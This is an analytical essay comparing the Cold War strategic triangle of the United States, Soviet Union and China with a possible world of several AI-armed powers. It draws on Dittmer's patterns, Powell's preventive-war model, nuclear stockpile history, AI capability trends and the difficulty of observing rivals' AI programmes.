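# How the Cold War Strategic Triangle Differs from a World of Several AI-Armed Powers

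## What was the Cold War strategic triangle, and what did it depend on?

The strategic triangle was the relationship between the United States, the Soviet Union and China from the early 1970s to 1989. Each government regarded the other two as important to its security, and relations between any two depended on the third. An arms agreement between Washington and Moscow alarmed Beijing, and closer ties between Washington and Beijing worried Moscow.

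For most of the Cold War, strategists thought in terms of two sides. The triangle is therefore the nuclear age's closest precedent for a world of several AI-armed powers, meaning actors whose military strength depends substantially on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that they control. The triangle depended partly on conditions specific to nuclear weapons and to three very large states, which limits how far the precedent applies.

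### From alliance to triangle

China and the Soviet Union entered the 1950s as allies. Late in that decade they began to quarrel openly over doctrine, leadership of the communist movement, and territory. Michigan State University's *Border Clashes with the Chinese* describes a war of words that divided communists throughout the world into pro-Soviet and pro-Chinese factions. China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. From the mid-1960s, both countries were moving troops to their long common border.

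On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River that the Russians call Damansky. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr 2001), an edition of declassified American files, puts the Soviet dead at about 50, but other research supports only a figure somewhat above 31. Soviet forces counterattacked on 15 March but failed to take the island. Over the following months Moscow mixed offers of talks with nuclear threats, and Soviet officials asked foreign governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites. By October most of the Chinese leadership had left Beijing because they expected an attack, but none came.

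After the clashes, China moved towards the United States only slowly. According to the US State Department's documentary history, President Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 and within days ordered officials to encourage speculation about a rapprochement. But his signals reached Beijing late and contradicted one another, and in September Mao Zedong and his premier, Zhou Enlai, still wrongly believed that Washington was backing Moscow. Mao had meanwhile asked four out-of-favour marshals to study China's position in the world. Their July 1969 report was the first official Chinese analysis to use the idea of a three-power triangle, and it advised opposing both superpowers. The marshals did not favour exploiting the rivalry between Moscow and Washington until September, when their chairman, Chen Yi, proposed reopening talks with the Americans without preconditions.

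Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly to Beijing in July 1971, and Nixon followed in February 1972. The usual explanation is that Nixon courted China to put pressure on the Soviet Union, but E-International Relations' *Nixon's Opening to China* argues that he mainly wanted long-term stability in Asia and that later writers have exaggerated the triangle's importance. The United States and China established full diplomatic relations on 1 January 1979.

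In the early 1980s China distanced itself from Washington and began to repair its relations with Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev's visit to Beijing in May 1989 completed the reconciliation and ended the Sino-Soviet hostility on which the triangle depended. The Asan Forum's *Giving a New Jolt to Strategic Triangle Analysis* dates the end of the era slightly later, to the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. By either date, the triangle ended while the arsenals still existed.

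### Dittmer's preconditions and patterns

In the most influential analysis, *The Strategic Triangle*, political scientist Lowell Dittmer (1981) named two preconditions for a triangular relationship. Each player must recognise the strategic importance of all three, and any two players' relationships with the third must affect their relationship with each other.

The triangle first required each power to see the other two as independent. A large, well-armed state does not count as a corner if the others treat it as somebody's junior partner, which is roughly how Washington saw China in the early 1950s. The Chinese marshals' report of 1969 is good evidence that Beijing had begun to think in terms of a triangle before the Americans arrived.

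The second precondition is about behaviour, and China's invasion of Vietnam in February 1979 illustrates it. In a study of the triangle and the Indochina crisis, Garrett found that the three-power relationship explained most of the American and Soviet response, while local conditions in Indochina explained little. On this account, each leadership took the third country into consideration when dealing with the second.

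Dittmer then sorted triangles by which pairs were on good terms. If each of the three relationships is either friendly or hostile, there are eight possible combinations, or four patterns if we ignore which country is in which position. Dittmer's 1981 article described three of these patterns and named them after domestic relationships. Yagodka and Wang (2024) report in *Interactive model of the China-US-Russia triangle relationship* that he later added the fourth, the "unit veto".

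| Pattern | Friendly relationships | Closest case, 1949–1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Ménage à trois | All three | None |
| Romantic triangle | Two, both of them with the pivot | The United States as pivot in the early 1970s |
| Stable marriage | One, with the third power shut out | China and the Soviet Union against the United States in the 1950s |
| Unit veto | None | The later 1960s, approximately |

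The pivot is the power that has better relations with each of the other two than they have with each other. Hallenberg and Karlsson's *A new strategic triangle* quotes Kissinger stating this idea as a rule of policy: Sino-Soviet hostility served the United States best while Washington kept "closer relations with each side than they did with each other". A power can therefore be the pivot while on poor terms with both of the others, provided that they are on even worse terms with each other. The table doesn't show such cases because it classes relations only as friendly or hostile.

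Patterns also change. In Dittmer's account, the players try to preserve an arrangement that suits them by signing a treaty or appealing to a shared ideology, and periodic crises then test their commitment. The Sino-Soviet alliance had both a treaty and a shared ideology, but it broke down within about a decade.

Dittmer made this tractable by assuming that states act rationally and by counting only their international gains and losses. He set domestic politics aside, arguing that a state's private reasons for joining a pattern do not affect its logic. That is fair, but it means the patterns describe what a sensible player would do in a given position, and in 1969 the players were often confused about their own position. The Cultural Revolution had wrecked China's diplomatic machinery, and its leaders were guessing at American intentions from press conferences and third-hand messages.

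Scholars have continued to use the triangle's terms since the Soviet Union collapsed. Yagodka and Wang classify present relations as a "stable marriage" of China and Russia against the United States, and Luchina (2025), in *Russia and China in the Great Strategic Triangle*, applies the triangle concept to the same three states as nuclear powers.

### Doubts about the concept in 1983

People who had worked with the triangle for more than a decade disagreed about whether it existed in any useful sense. On 5 and 6 May 1983, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute with close ties to the military, brought thirty-five senior officials and foreign-policy specialists together in Washington to discuss it. The Pentagon's policy office sponsored the meeting, which took place while Moscow and Beijing were discussing normal relations. *Managing the Strategic Triangle* (Levin and Pollack,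 1984) summarises the discussion without attributing views to individuals.

Some participants thought the concept was misleading, mainly because the three powers were so unequal. China was by far the weakest, but a triangle suggests parity. They added that the triangle left out other countries that mattered, such as Japan, which was central to Chinese policy.

Others thought the triangle described the world accurately and that policymakers could not escape it, because the three countries were so large that whatever two of them did was bound to affect the third. Still others called it a metaphor, useful as shorthand as long as nobody treated it as dogma.

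The participants agreed more about the history. Most held that the "heyday" of the early 1970s, as seen from Washington, had depended on an acute Soviet threat to a China still recovering from the Cultural Revolution, and on a Soviet leadership eager for détente and for SALT I, the first treaty on strategic arms. They thought these circumstances were unlikely to recur. The participants also agreed that the "swing" position (their term for the pivot) had passed to China by 1983.

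One sceptic doubted that any state could hold the pivot position for long, since a friend of two enemies will sooner or later come under pressure to choose between them. Others answered that the United States held it from 1971 to 1980, if that only required having better relations with each communist power than either had with the other. Both sides had a point, because they were using different standards. If the pivot needs real cooperation with both sides, the United States held the position for perhaps three or four years.

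The workshop is evidence of what informed Americans thought, and Soviet and Chinese officials might have given a different account. The asymmetry objection does not contradict Dittmer's preconditions, which do not require the three powers to be equally strong, and nearly all the participants accepted that policy towards one communist power affected dealings with the other. But their doubts undermine the idea that the triangle would reliably start working again wherever three powers were rivals.

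### What the triangle rested on

Neither of Dittmer's preconditions involves weapons, so three AI-armed powers could satisfy both. Each could recognise the other two as important and watch what they were doing together. If the Cold War precedent doesn't apply to such powers, it is probably because they lack some of the conditions that let three governments recognise, measure and threaten one another with some confidence for most of twenty years. Five of these conditions stand out.

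- Arsenals changed slowly, over years or decades, so that each government had time to notice a shift in the balance and to look for new partners before the shift was complete.
- Missiles, bombers and submarines were large objects that rivals could count, which gave the three powers a roughly common picture of who was strong and who was weak.
- A small nuclear force offered China, the weakest of the three, enough safety to act as a power in its own right.
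- A major attack would have come from a state that the victim could name, and so threats of retaliation had a clear address.
- The same three states were the players throughout, and each knew whose dealings it had to watch.

These conditions held imperfectly. Dittmer wrote in 1981 that multiple warheads and better accuracy had led some Western observers to fear a disabling Soviet first strike, and that Soviet observers might plausibly have feared the reverse. "Slow" in the first condition means slow enough for diplomacy to keep up.

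The conditions about small forces and traceable attacks are both based on the idea of assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after being struck first. This requires a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons likely enough to survive a first strike that their owner can use them in retaliation. The force can be smaller than the attacker's, as long as the attacker cannot count on destroying all of it and its owner knows whom to hit. A state that meets both requirements can stay independent of stronger neighbours, which is a large part of what makes it a corner of the triangle rather than a client.

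The conditions also supported one another. Being able to count a rival's missiles was more useful because the count would still be about right a year later. Because the triangle consisted of the same three powers throughout, there would be few suspects after an attack, which made it easier to trace. So if AI weakened one condition, it might also weaken others that seemed secure when considered separately.

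### How to test an analogy

People often compare AI to nuclear weapons, and others often object that the two are too different to compare. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, and groups them by the problem they address: the early control of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

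Critics point to substantial differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Nuclear weapons are narrowly military, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear work from early on. AI is developing quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about how dangerous it is because no event comparable to Hiroshima has settled the question.

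Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful because the cases differ. She found that much of the literature does not try to copy nuclear policy. Some authors adapt nuclear concepts. Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), for example, based their version of deterrence on the threat that rivals would sabotage any project bidding for AI dominance. Other authors look for warnings. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed in part because the Soviet Union thought it would lock in American superiority, and a plan for AI that froze one country's lead could be rejected for the same reason. Nuclear history also shows that serious people once considered very ambitious schemes, which makes it easier to discuss such schemes now. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be alike in every important respect. Hatz thinks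 we learn something even when we discover that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

The argument is sound, though her sample leans towards it. She included only works that engage with a nuclear case or theory and make recommendations for AI, so her 43 works would leave out most writers who dismissed the analogy in general terms. A review of how scholars use a comparison also cannot show that their conclusions are right. None of her four headings deals with politics among three powers, and most of the strategic writing she covers takes its lessons from the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union.

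Hatz's reply does establish that a list of differences settles nothing, because any two cases differ in countless ways, most of them harmless to the analogy. Here, a disanalogy is a difference that breaks an inference from one case to the other. To find one, we identify a feature of the original case and a conclusion that people use it to support, then ask whether the conclusion still follows without the feature.

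Proposals for an international AI agency offer a worked example, which requires defining a few terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developers train and run these models on compute, meaning chips and processing power. Training produces the model weights, a very long set of numbers, and anyone who copies the weights has the model.

Many proposals for tracking dangerous AI are modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The inspectors can do this because uranium and plutonium are physical substances that can be detected and measured. The same approach fails for software, because a file has no bulk and gives off no radiation. A narrower version may work for compute, since chips are physical objects and few firms can make the most advanced ones. Hatz notes that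 even this version has limits, because chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and the release of a model's weights, which has no direct nuclear parallel, could undermine controls on hardware.

The physical difference between a warhead, which is a heavy object, and an AI model, which is a file, does not affect Dittmer's second precondition. If two powers share a model and a third feels threatened, the third has a reason to change its policy, just as Moscow had when Washington and Beijing drew together.

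The test also requires checking whether something else in the new case does the same job as a missing feature. For example, rivals who cannot count one another's weapons might learn enough from spies or published test results. An inference fails only if no adequate substitute exists, and judging whether a substitute is adequate requires evidence about AI that nuclear history cannot provide.

The strategic triangle happened only once, and several works in Hatz's review warn about arguing from a single historical case. All five conditions were broadly present, so the history alone cannot show which of them the triangle needed and which merely happened to be there. To argue that the triangle depended on one of them, one has to explain which decision in Washington, Moscow or Beijing would have gone differently without it.

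## How quickly can the balance of power shift?

During the triangle years, nuclear arsenals changed slowly enough for diplomacy to keep up. The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in August 1949 but did not reach rough parity with the United States in long-range missiles until around 1970. China tested its first weapon in October 1964, but its first missile able to reach all of the continental United States, the DF-5, did not enter service until about 1981. By then the triangle was a decade old and China was starting to distance itself from Washington.

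### The nuclear pace

The nuclear stockpile figures below are rounded from estimates like those Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen made for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The figures for China are the least certain.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 5 | 0 |
| 1960 | 18,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 1970 | 26,000 | 11,700 | 50 |
| 1980 | 24,000 | 30,700 | 200 |
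| 1990 | 21,400 | 33,000 | 230 |

Nuclear arsenals changed slowly in the decades when the strategic triangle existed, but they had grown quickly before then. The American stockpile grew about sixtyfold in the 1950s, doubling roughly every twenty months. In the 1970s, the American total fell slightly, the Soviet total took about seven years to double, and China added perhaps fifteen warheads a year.

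China's recent build-up has been much faster. The US Defense Department estimated the Chinese stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 by 2024, and expects more than 1,000 by 2030. Tripling in four years implies a doubling time of about two and a half years. So the first of the triangle's five conditions describes a period of nuclear history and may not be a permanent property of nuclear weapons. But even the fastest of these build-ups after 1960 took years to change what either side could do to the other.

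### The pace of AI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in 50% of attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How Fast Is Autonomous AI Cyber Capability Advancing?* (May 2026), using METR's stricter 80% success threshold. Four months is a reasonable round figure for the doubling time, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and the strongest models have reached that limit.

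Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. The top score rose from 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and first place changed hands several times in between. In most of those changes, one company overtook another, and many of the companies are in the same country. The changes are evidence of how quickly a technical lead can disappear, but weaker evidence about the balance between states, since the United States is no worse off against China when one American company overtakes another.

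### What a lead is worth

The same lead in time can be trivial or large, depending on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months and one power trails its rival by *L* months, the leader's capability is 2^(*L*/*d*) times the follower's.

A four-month lag gives a ratio of 2 if *d* is four months, but only 1.12 if *d* is two years. The ratio depends on which AI trend we use. For the same lag, METR's figure of 89 days gives a ratio of about 2.6, and its longer-run figure of 196 days gives about 1.5.

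Rapid growth doesn't necessarily upset the balance, because the ratio between leader and follower stays constant as long as the lag does. But the faster the growth, the more a change in the lag shifts the ratio. A follower might gain one month by stealing a model, or because the leader has paused its work after an accident. The ratio would then fall by 16% with a four-month doubling time, but by 3% with a two-year doubling time.

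The formula also shows roughly how much a capability can grow while governments negotiate. Thirty-five months passed between the fighting on Zhenbao in March 1969 and Nixon's arrival in Beijing in February 1972. In that time, a capability that doubles every two years grows less than threefold, while one that doubles every four months grows more than four hundredfold. Diplomats can work faster than they did in 1969, but probably not a hundred times faster.

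These are ratios of the length of tasks that models can complete on a set of tests, mostly in software. Doubling that length does not double the military strength of a model's owner.

### Why a fast shift can cause a war

A state that is losing power relative to a rival may consider a preventive attack, made now because the state expects to be weaker later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains why this can happen even when neither side has misunderstood the other.

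War destroys things that both sides value, so there is always some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Political scientists give two main reasons why states fail to reach it: they misjudge each other's strength or resolve (an information problem), or they cannot trust each other to keep the bargain (a commitment problem). Powell thinks scholars have paid too much attention to information problems. In a later handbook chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he points out that a quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, even though the two sides usually know each other's capabilities quite well after a few years of fighting.

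A simplified version of his model has two states dividing a stream of benefits worth 1 in each period. It uses these quantities:

- *q*₁ is the declining state's chance of winning a war fought now, and *q*₂ is its chance next period, after power has shifted.
- *c* is the lasting cost of war to each state, as a share of each period's benefits.
- δ, the discount factor, is the value today of a benefit worth 1 next period.

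If the declining state attacks now, it can expect (*q*₁ − *c*)/(1 − δ), which is the value of its chance of winning the whole stream, less the damage. If it waits, the most that the rising state can hand over this period is everything, worth 1. From the next period the rising state will be stronger, and it will offer only what war would then be worth to its rival. It can promise to be more generous, but nothing will make it keep the promise. Attack therefore pays when

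(*q*₁ − *c*)/(1 − δ) > 1 + δ(*q*₂ − *c*)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

*q*₁ − δ*q*₂ > (1 − δ)(1 + *c*).

If δ = 0.9 and *c* = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11. If the declining state's odds fall from 0.50 to 0.40 in a single period, the left-hand side is 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14, and the declining state does better by attacking. If the odds fall by 0.01 in each of ten periods, the left-hand side starts at 0.059 and falls to 0.05. The declining state ends up just as weak, but at each step the rising state can offer it enough to make waiting worthwhile.

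Ten small steps are safe only if they are also slow. If a period is a year, the declining state in this example attacks when it expects to lose about seven percentage points in a year. That threshold barely changes if we divide the year into months and adjust the discount factor to match. Ten one-point steps taken a month apart would therefore trigger an attack.

The threshold also depends on which state makes the offers. In the version above, the rising state makes them and keeps whatever the two sides save by avoiding war. The declining state attacks if it expects its odds of winning to fall below about 0.43. In the 2006 article, the declining state makes the offers, so peace is worth more to it. With the same discount factor and a war that destroys a tenth of the benefits, its odds would have to fall to about 0.32 before it attacked.

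These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates. Powell says that models of this kind are too general to calibrate, and that the required shift may seem implausibly large. A state that expects to decline can also offset part of the loss by spending more on weapons. A third country can help too, if its assistance increases what the rising state can offer. In a triangle, the declining state might instead improve its odds by finding a new partner, which is roughly what China did after 1969, but it has to do so before the shift is complete.

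Krainin (2015), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, extended the model to shifts over many periods and found that a slow but persistent decline can also lead to war, sometimes after a delay. A declining state may tolerate each year's loss but find the total loss it expects unacceptable. This suggests that the slow pace of change in the triangle's arsenals helped stability but could have failed to preserve it under other circumstances.

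### Two attacks on China that never came

American and Soviet leaders each had a chance to act on this logic against China. President John F. Kennedy took the idea seriously. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reports that another official remembered him wondering aloud whether "kind of an anonymous airplane" could destroy China's nuclear facilities, since there were only a couple of them.

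In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent the defence secretary a study of ways to make China accept a nuclear test ban. Declassified papers in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001) show that the options ranged from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons facilities. The Chiefs thought joint action with Moscow had the best chance of success, and they admitted that even open military force might fail. In May Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador, who did not want to discuss it. In September Bundy talked to the head of Taiwan's intelligence service about ways to delay the Chinese programme, and American officials began to consider a commando raid.

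In October 1963, Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change very much. He expected the United States to remain overwhelmingly stronger and China to have good reason to be cautious. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his judgement that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry". But the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified files, notes that a related State Department study from the same month found "direct military value" in the bomb as a deterrent against attack on Chinese territory.

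Johnson also doubted that an attack would work, because Washington could not be sure of destroying everything and China could rebuild. He was right, because American intelligence had wrongly assumed that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. China tested its bomb, which used uranium, on 16 October.

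This outcome fits Powell's model, since an analyst predicted a small shift in power and no attack followed, but it does not confirm the model. The Diplomat's title also gives the study too much credit. Burr and Richelson describe other reasons for restraint, including a presidential election and Moscow's refusal to cooperate, and Bundy was still attracted to force after reading Robert Johnson's arguments. The war in the model is also all-or-nothing, unlike a raid on a few buildings. The attacker would lose less in a raid, but it might only delay the shift in power.

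However, the decision to leave China alone might have gone differently if arsenals had changed faster. Johnson could call the asymmetry basic because China was many years away from threatening American cities. If he had expected the first test to lead to dozens of intercontinental missiles within a year or two, his main argument for restraint would have been much weaker.

The Soviet hints of 1969 are a harder test. Soviet and Chinese troops had just fought on their common border. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 but still had only a few dozen warheads and almost no way to deliver them to Moscow. If Soviet leaders believed they would have to fight China eventually, this was a good time to do it. In August 1969 Boris Davydov, a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, asked a State Department official what the United States would do if Moscow attacked China's nuclear sites.

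The attack never came, and it is unclear how close it was. The hints may have been meant mainly to frighten Beijing into negotiating, and the two governments did open border talks that October. Soviet leaders also had to consider that an attack could lead to a long land war with the world's most populous country, and the Americans gave them no encouragement. The slow growth of China's arsenal made it easier to wait, but so did these other considerations. In both cases, the declining power was still far stronger than its rival. Two AI-armed powers with nearly equal capabilities would have a smaller margin of safety.

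### From capability to power

Powell's model uses the probability of winning a war, whereas AI benchmarks measure performance on tests. To connect them, suppose a state's probability of winning equaled its share of the two sides' combined AI capability. If the two sides started equal and capability doubled every four months, a rival that gained a four-month lead within a year would cut the state's probability of winning from 0.50 to 0.33, well past the seven-point threshold in the example. If capability doubled every two years, the probability would fall only to 0.47.

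The supposition greatly overstates AI's effect on fighting power. Wars also depend on munitions, geography, training, allies and nuclear weapons, and armed forces take time to learn how to use a new technology. *Engines of Power* (2023), which compares AI with electricity, cites a standard definition of military effectiveness as the process by which armed forces "convert resources into fighting power". A better AI model is one of those resources. If doubling AI capability added only a tenth to a country's fighting power, the four-month lead would cut its rival's odds by between two and three percentage points, and the incentive to attack in the example would disappear.

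The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) argues that building AGI first "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". The state that had it would need to find tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and then turn the results into wealth, influence or military strength. This might be unworkable in some areas.

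This is the best reason to doubt that the balance of power will shift as fast as benchmark scores improve, though it is less persuasive for some uses of AI. A new fighter aircraft needs a factory and trained pilots, but a model that is better at breaking into computer networks can be used soon after its training ends. A state could therefore gain quickly in cyber operations but slowly in other areas. CNAS also describes its analysis as informed speculation, since no historical case of AGI exists to test it against.

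Beliefs may matter more than the actual rate of conversion. A government decides whether to attack based on what it expects a rival to become, and that expectation can be wrong. Kennedy and his aides explored using force before anyone had thoroughly analyzed what a Chinese bomb would do. CNAS itself recommends that American officials run an exercise on when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, so it evidently does not expect slow conversion to make the question of intervention irrelevant.

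### Would a faster transition be safer?

If rapid change creates incentives to attack, slowing AI development may be a remedy. Miles Brundage, formerly a policy researcher at OpenAI, argues for this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), and the political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees in the same volume.

Kreps worries about the period before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Governments in this period know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what those rivals intend, so they tend to assume the worst. Her precedent is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union stumbled through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba before each had a settled understanding of the other. A shorter period of uncertainty would leave less time for such mistakes.

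She also expects AGI to help prevent crises once it exists. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, and to spot consequences their own staff had missed. If rivals' systems produced broadly similar forecasts, their leaders would have a common starting point for negotiation. The systems would not need to be identical or shared, as long as they used compatible testing and reporting methods.

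Her argument requires moderate transparency, enough for governments to follow one another's progress through published evaluations and the scale of computing. She acknowledges that this creates a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that doesn't, and that China in particular might prefer secrecy. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so a transition that is fast by that standard might still be much slower than the one Brundage has in mind.

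Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. He thinks competition at that pace makes everyone careless. Companies that sometimes allowed months for outside safety testing now allow weeks or days, and the leading developers' policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. He expects governments to behave similarly once they think their security is at stake.

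Brundage's argument about war directly challenges the Cold War analogy. The superpowers' relationship became fairly stable only after they had spent a long time developing ideas such as mutually assured destruction, investing in diplomacy and setting up military contacts. With AI, he writes, the strategic situation could change "within weeks or months". A state might then strike on incomplete information because it believed that its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons. A hotline would not be much use in the "flash war" that Brundage also warns of, in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and do serious damage before any human understands what is happening.

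His evidence for the pace comes largely from the private sector, where the leading product can change in a month. Like Epoch's rankings, this does not show that the military balance can change as quickly. The evidence of corner-cutting is more direct because it concerns how organisations behave under competitive pressure. However, armed forces may be more cautious than software companies when a failure could kill their own people.

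Kreps and Brundage are partly addressing different causes of war. Kreps's remedy is for the information problem, because governments that learn the truth sooner have less time in which to misjudge one another. Powell's result holds even when both sides know everything, so a declining side with better information about a rapid shift might conclude that it needs to act at once. A faster transition could therefore reduce the risk of war through misjudgment while increasing the risk that the declining side attacks before it loses its advantage.

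Transparency could help with both. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro on military investments that take time to produce results. If a rival can see such an investment from the start, it can threaten to attack before the results arrive. The investing state knows this and does not invest, so there is no shift in power to fight over. In this account, preventive war requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building.

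How much warning rivals get of a shift in AI power depends on what causes it. A large data centre takes many months to build and is difficult to hide, so rivals have time to object. A better training method might give a developer a comparable advantage with no new construction, and the first sign rivals see could be the finished model.

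## Can rivals measure each other's strength?

By the early 1970s Washington and Moscow each knew, to within a small margin, how many missile launchers the other had. SALT I depended on this knowledge, because neither superpower would have accepted limits it could not check. In May 1972 the two governments froze their launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles at the existing totals of 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet. The Soviet negotiators did not volunteer figures for their own forces, so both delegations worked from American counts. The freeze mattered to the triangle because the United States could be the pivot only while it had something to offer Moscow as well as Beijing.

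### How the superpowers counted

Satellites could eventually find the superpowers' missile silos, which took many months to build, needed roads and fences, and never moved. They could also watch the few shipyards that built missile submarines and the airfields where bombers stood. Both superpowers had to test new missiles over thousands of kilometres, and each side's ships and radar stations recorded the other's flights. Seismographs on other continents detected nuclear tests. SALT I protected this monitoring because each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal its own launchers.

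Some of this visibility was a by-product of decisions made for other reasons. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, military planners had moved the missiles into hardened silos to help them survive an attack, while the space agencies kept their liquid-fuelled rockets above ground because they wanted to lift heavier loads. After that, an observer could tell a weapon from a space launcher at a glance.

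China could see much less of its rivals' forces. It first recovered photographs from its own satellite in 1975. During Nixon's visit in February 1972, Kissinger described the Soviet forces facing China to Marshal Ye Jianying, one of the four marshals who had studied China's position in 1969. As the pivot of the triangle, the United States could trade information about the military balance, among other things.

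Launcher counts also missed the number of warheads and their accuracy. The number of American missile launchers stayed the same through the 1970s while the number of strategic warheads roughly doubled, because engineers had learned to put several on one missile. SALT II, which the two sides signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted every missile of a given type as carrying several warheads once a side had tested that type with them. Accuracy was even harder to measure. In 1985 the CIA concluded that the SS-19, one of the main Soviet missiles, was much less accurate than it had believed. For years, American fears of a disabling first strike had rested partly on the earlier estimate.

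China's first nuclear test shows that rivals can see one part of a weapons programme while another stays hidden. In 1964 American satellites photographed the test tower at Lop Nor, in the western desert, but analysts still doubted that a test was close because they had made a mistaken assumption about plutonium.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

The worst American failure to measure Soviet strength came before reconnaissance satellites. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In 1957 and 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Politicians began to speak of a "missile gap", and Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

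American analysts had seen Soviet test flights but not the missiles, so they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would build that many. U-2 spy planes covered only part of the country, and the flights ended when Soviet air defences shot one down in May 1960. That August, US intelligence agencies disagreed on how many missiles the Soviet Union would have by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, the CIA about 150 and the Air Force about 200.

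Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite, returned its first film the same month. By September 1961 analysts had enough pictures to cut the estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number seems to have been four. Soviet planners had found their first missile too cumbersome to deploy in quantity and were waiting for a better one. Meanwhile, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

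The error affected both the United States and China. The United States built up its own missile force quickly and was soon far ahead. Sputnik had also impressed Mao. In Moscow in November 1957 he declared that the East wind was prevailing over the West wind, and in the following years the Chinese complained that Khrushchev was too timid with the Americans. But Khrushchev knew how few missiles he had. An inflated idea of Soviet strength probably helped turn China and the Soviet Union against each other.

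Mistakes continued after satellites came into use. In 1974 the strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared American forecasts from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed, and found that most had been too low. But these were errors in predicting future forces, and from 1961 onwards the superpowers disagreed fairly little about how many launchers existed at a given moment.

### What outsiders can see of an AI programme

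An AI programme also has large physical parts, and a rival can watch its chips, data centres and power supply with methods a Cold War analyst would recognise. But these are only a loose guide to what the programme can do.

| Part of the programme | How a rival might learn of it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales and customs records, informants | Whether they are training new models or running existing ones |
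| Data centres | Satellite images, building permits | Who uses them, and for what |
| Power use | Grid connections, waste heat | How much capability each unit of power buys |
| Released models | Direct testing | How much better the unreleased ones are |
| Algorithms and training methods | Published papers, departing staff, espionage | Almost everything, if the developer keeps quiet |
| Military use | Exercises, combat | How well the armed forces would use the models in a larger war |

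In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold centres his criticism of mutual assured AI malfunction on the difficulty of observing rivals' progress. The proposal works only if rivals can tell when a project is getting dangerous. Its proponents mostly want to watch compute, chips and data centres, but Arnold thinks that new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much, and none of these would show up in satellite images. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, another government might wrongly infer that it was racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

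His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 was roughly competitive with the best American reasoning models of the time and had apparently cost much less to build. A week later Nvidia, the leading chip designer, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. AI Frontiers quotes *The Cipher Brief*, an intelligence newsletter, as reporting that senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise, which suggested that American intelligence had given no clear warning.

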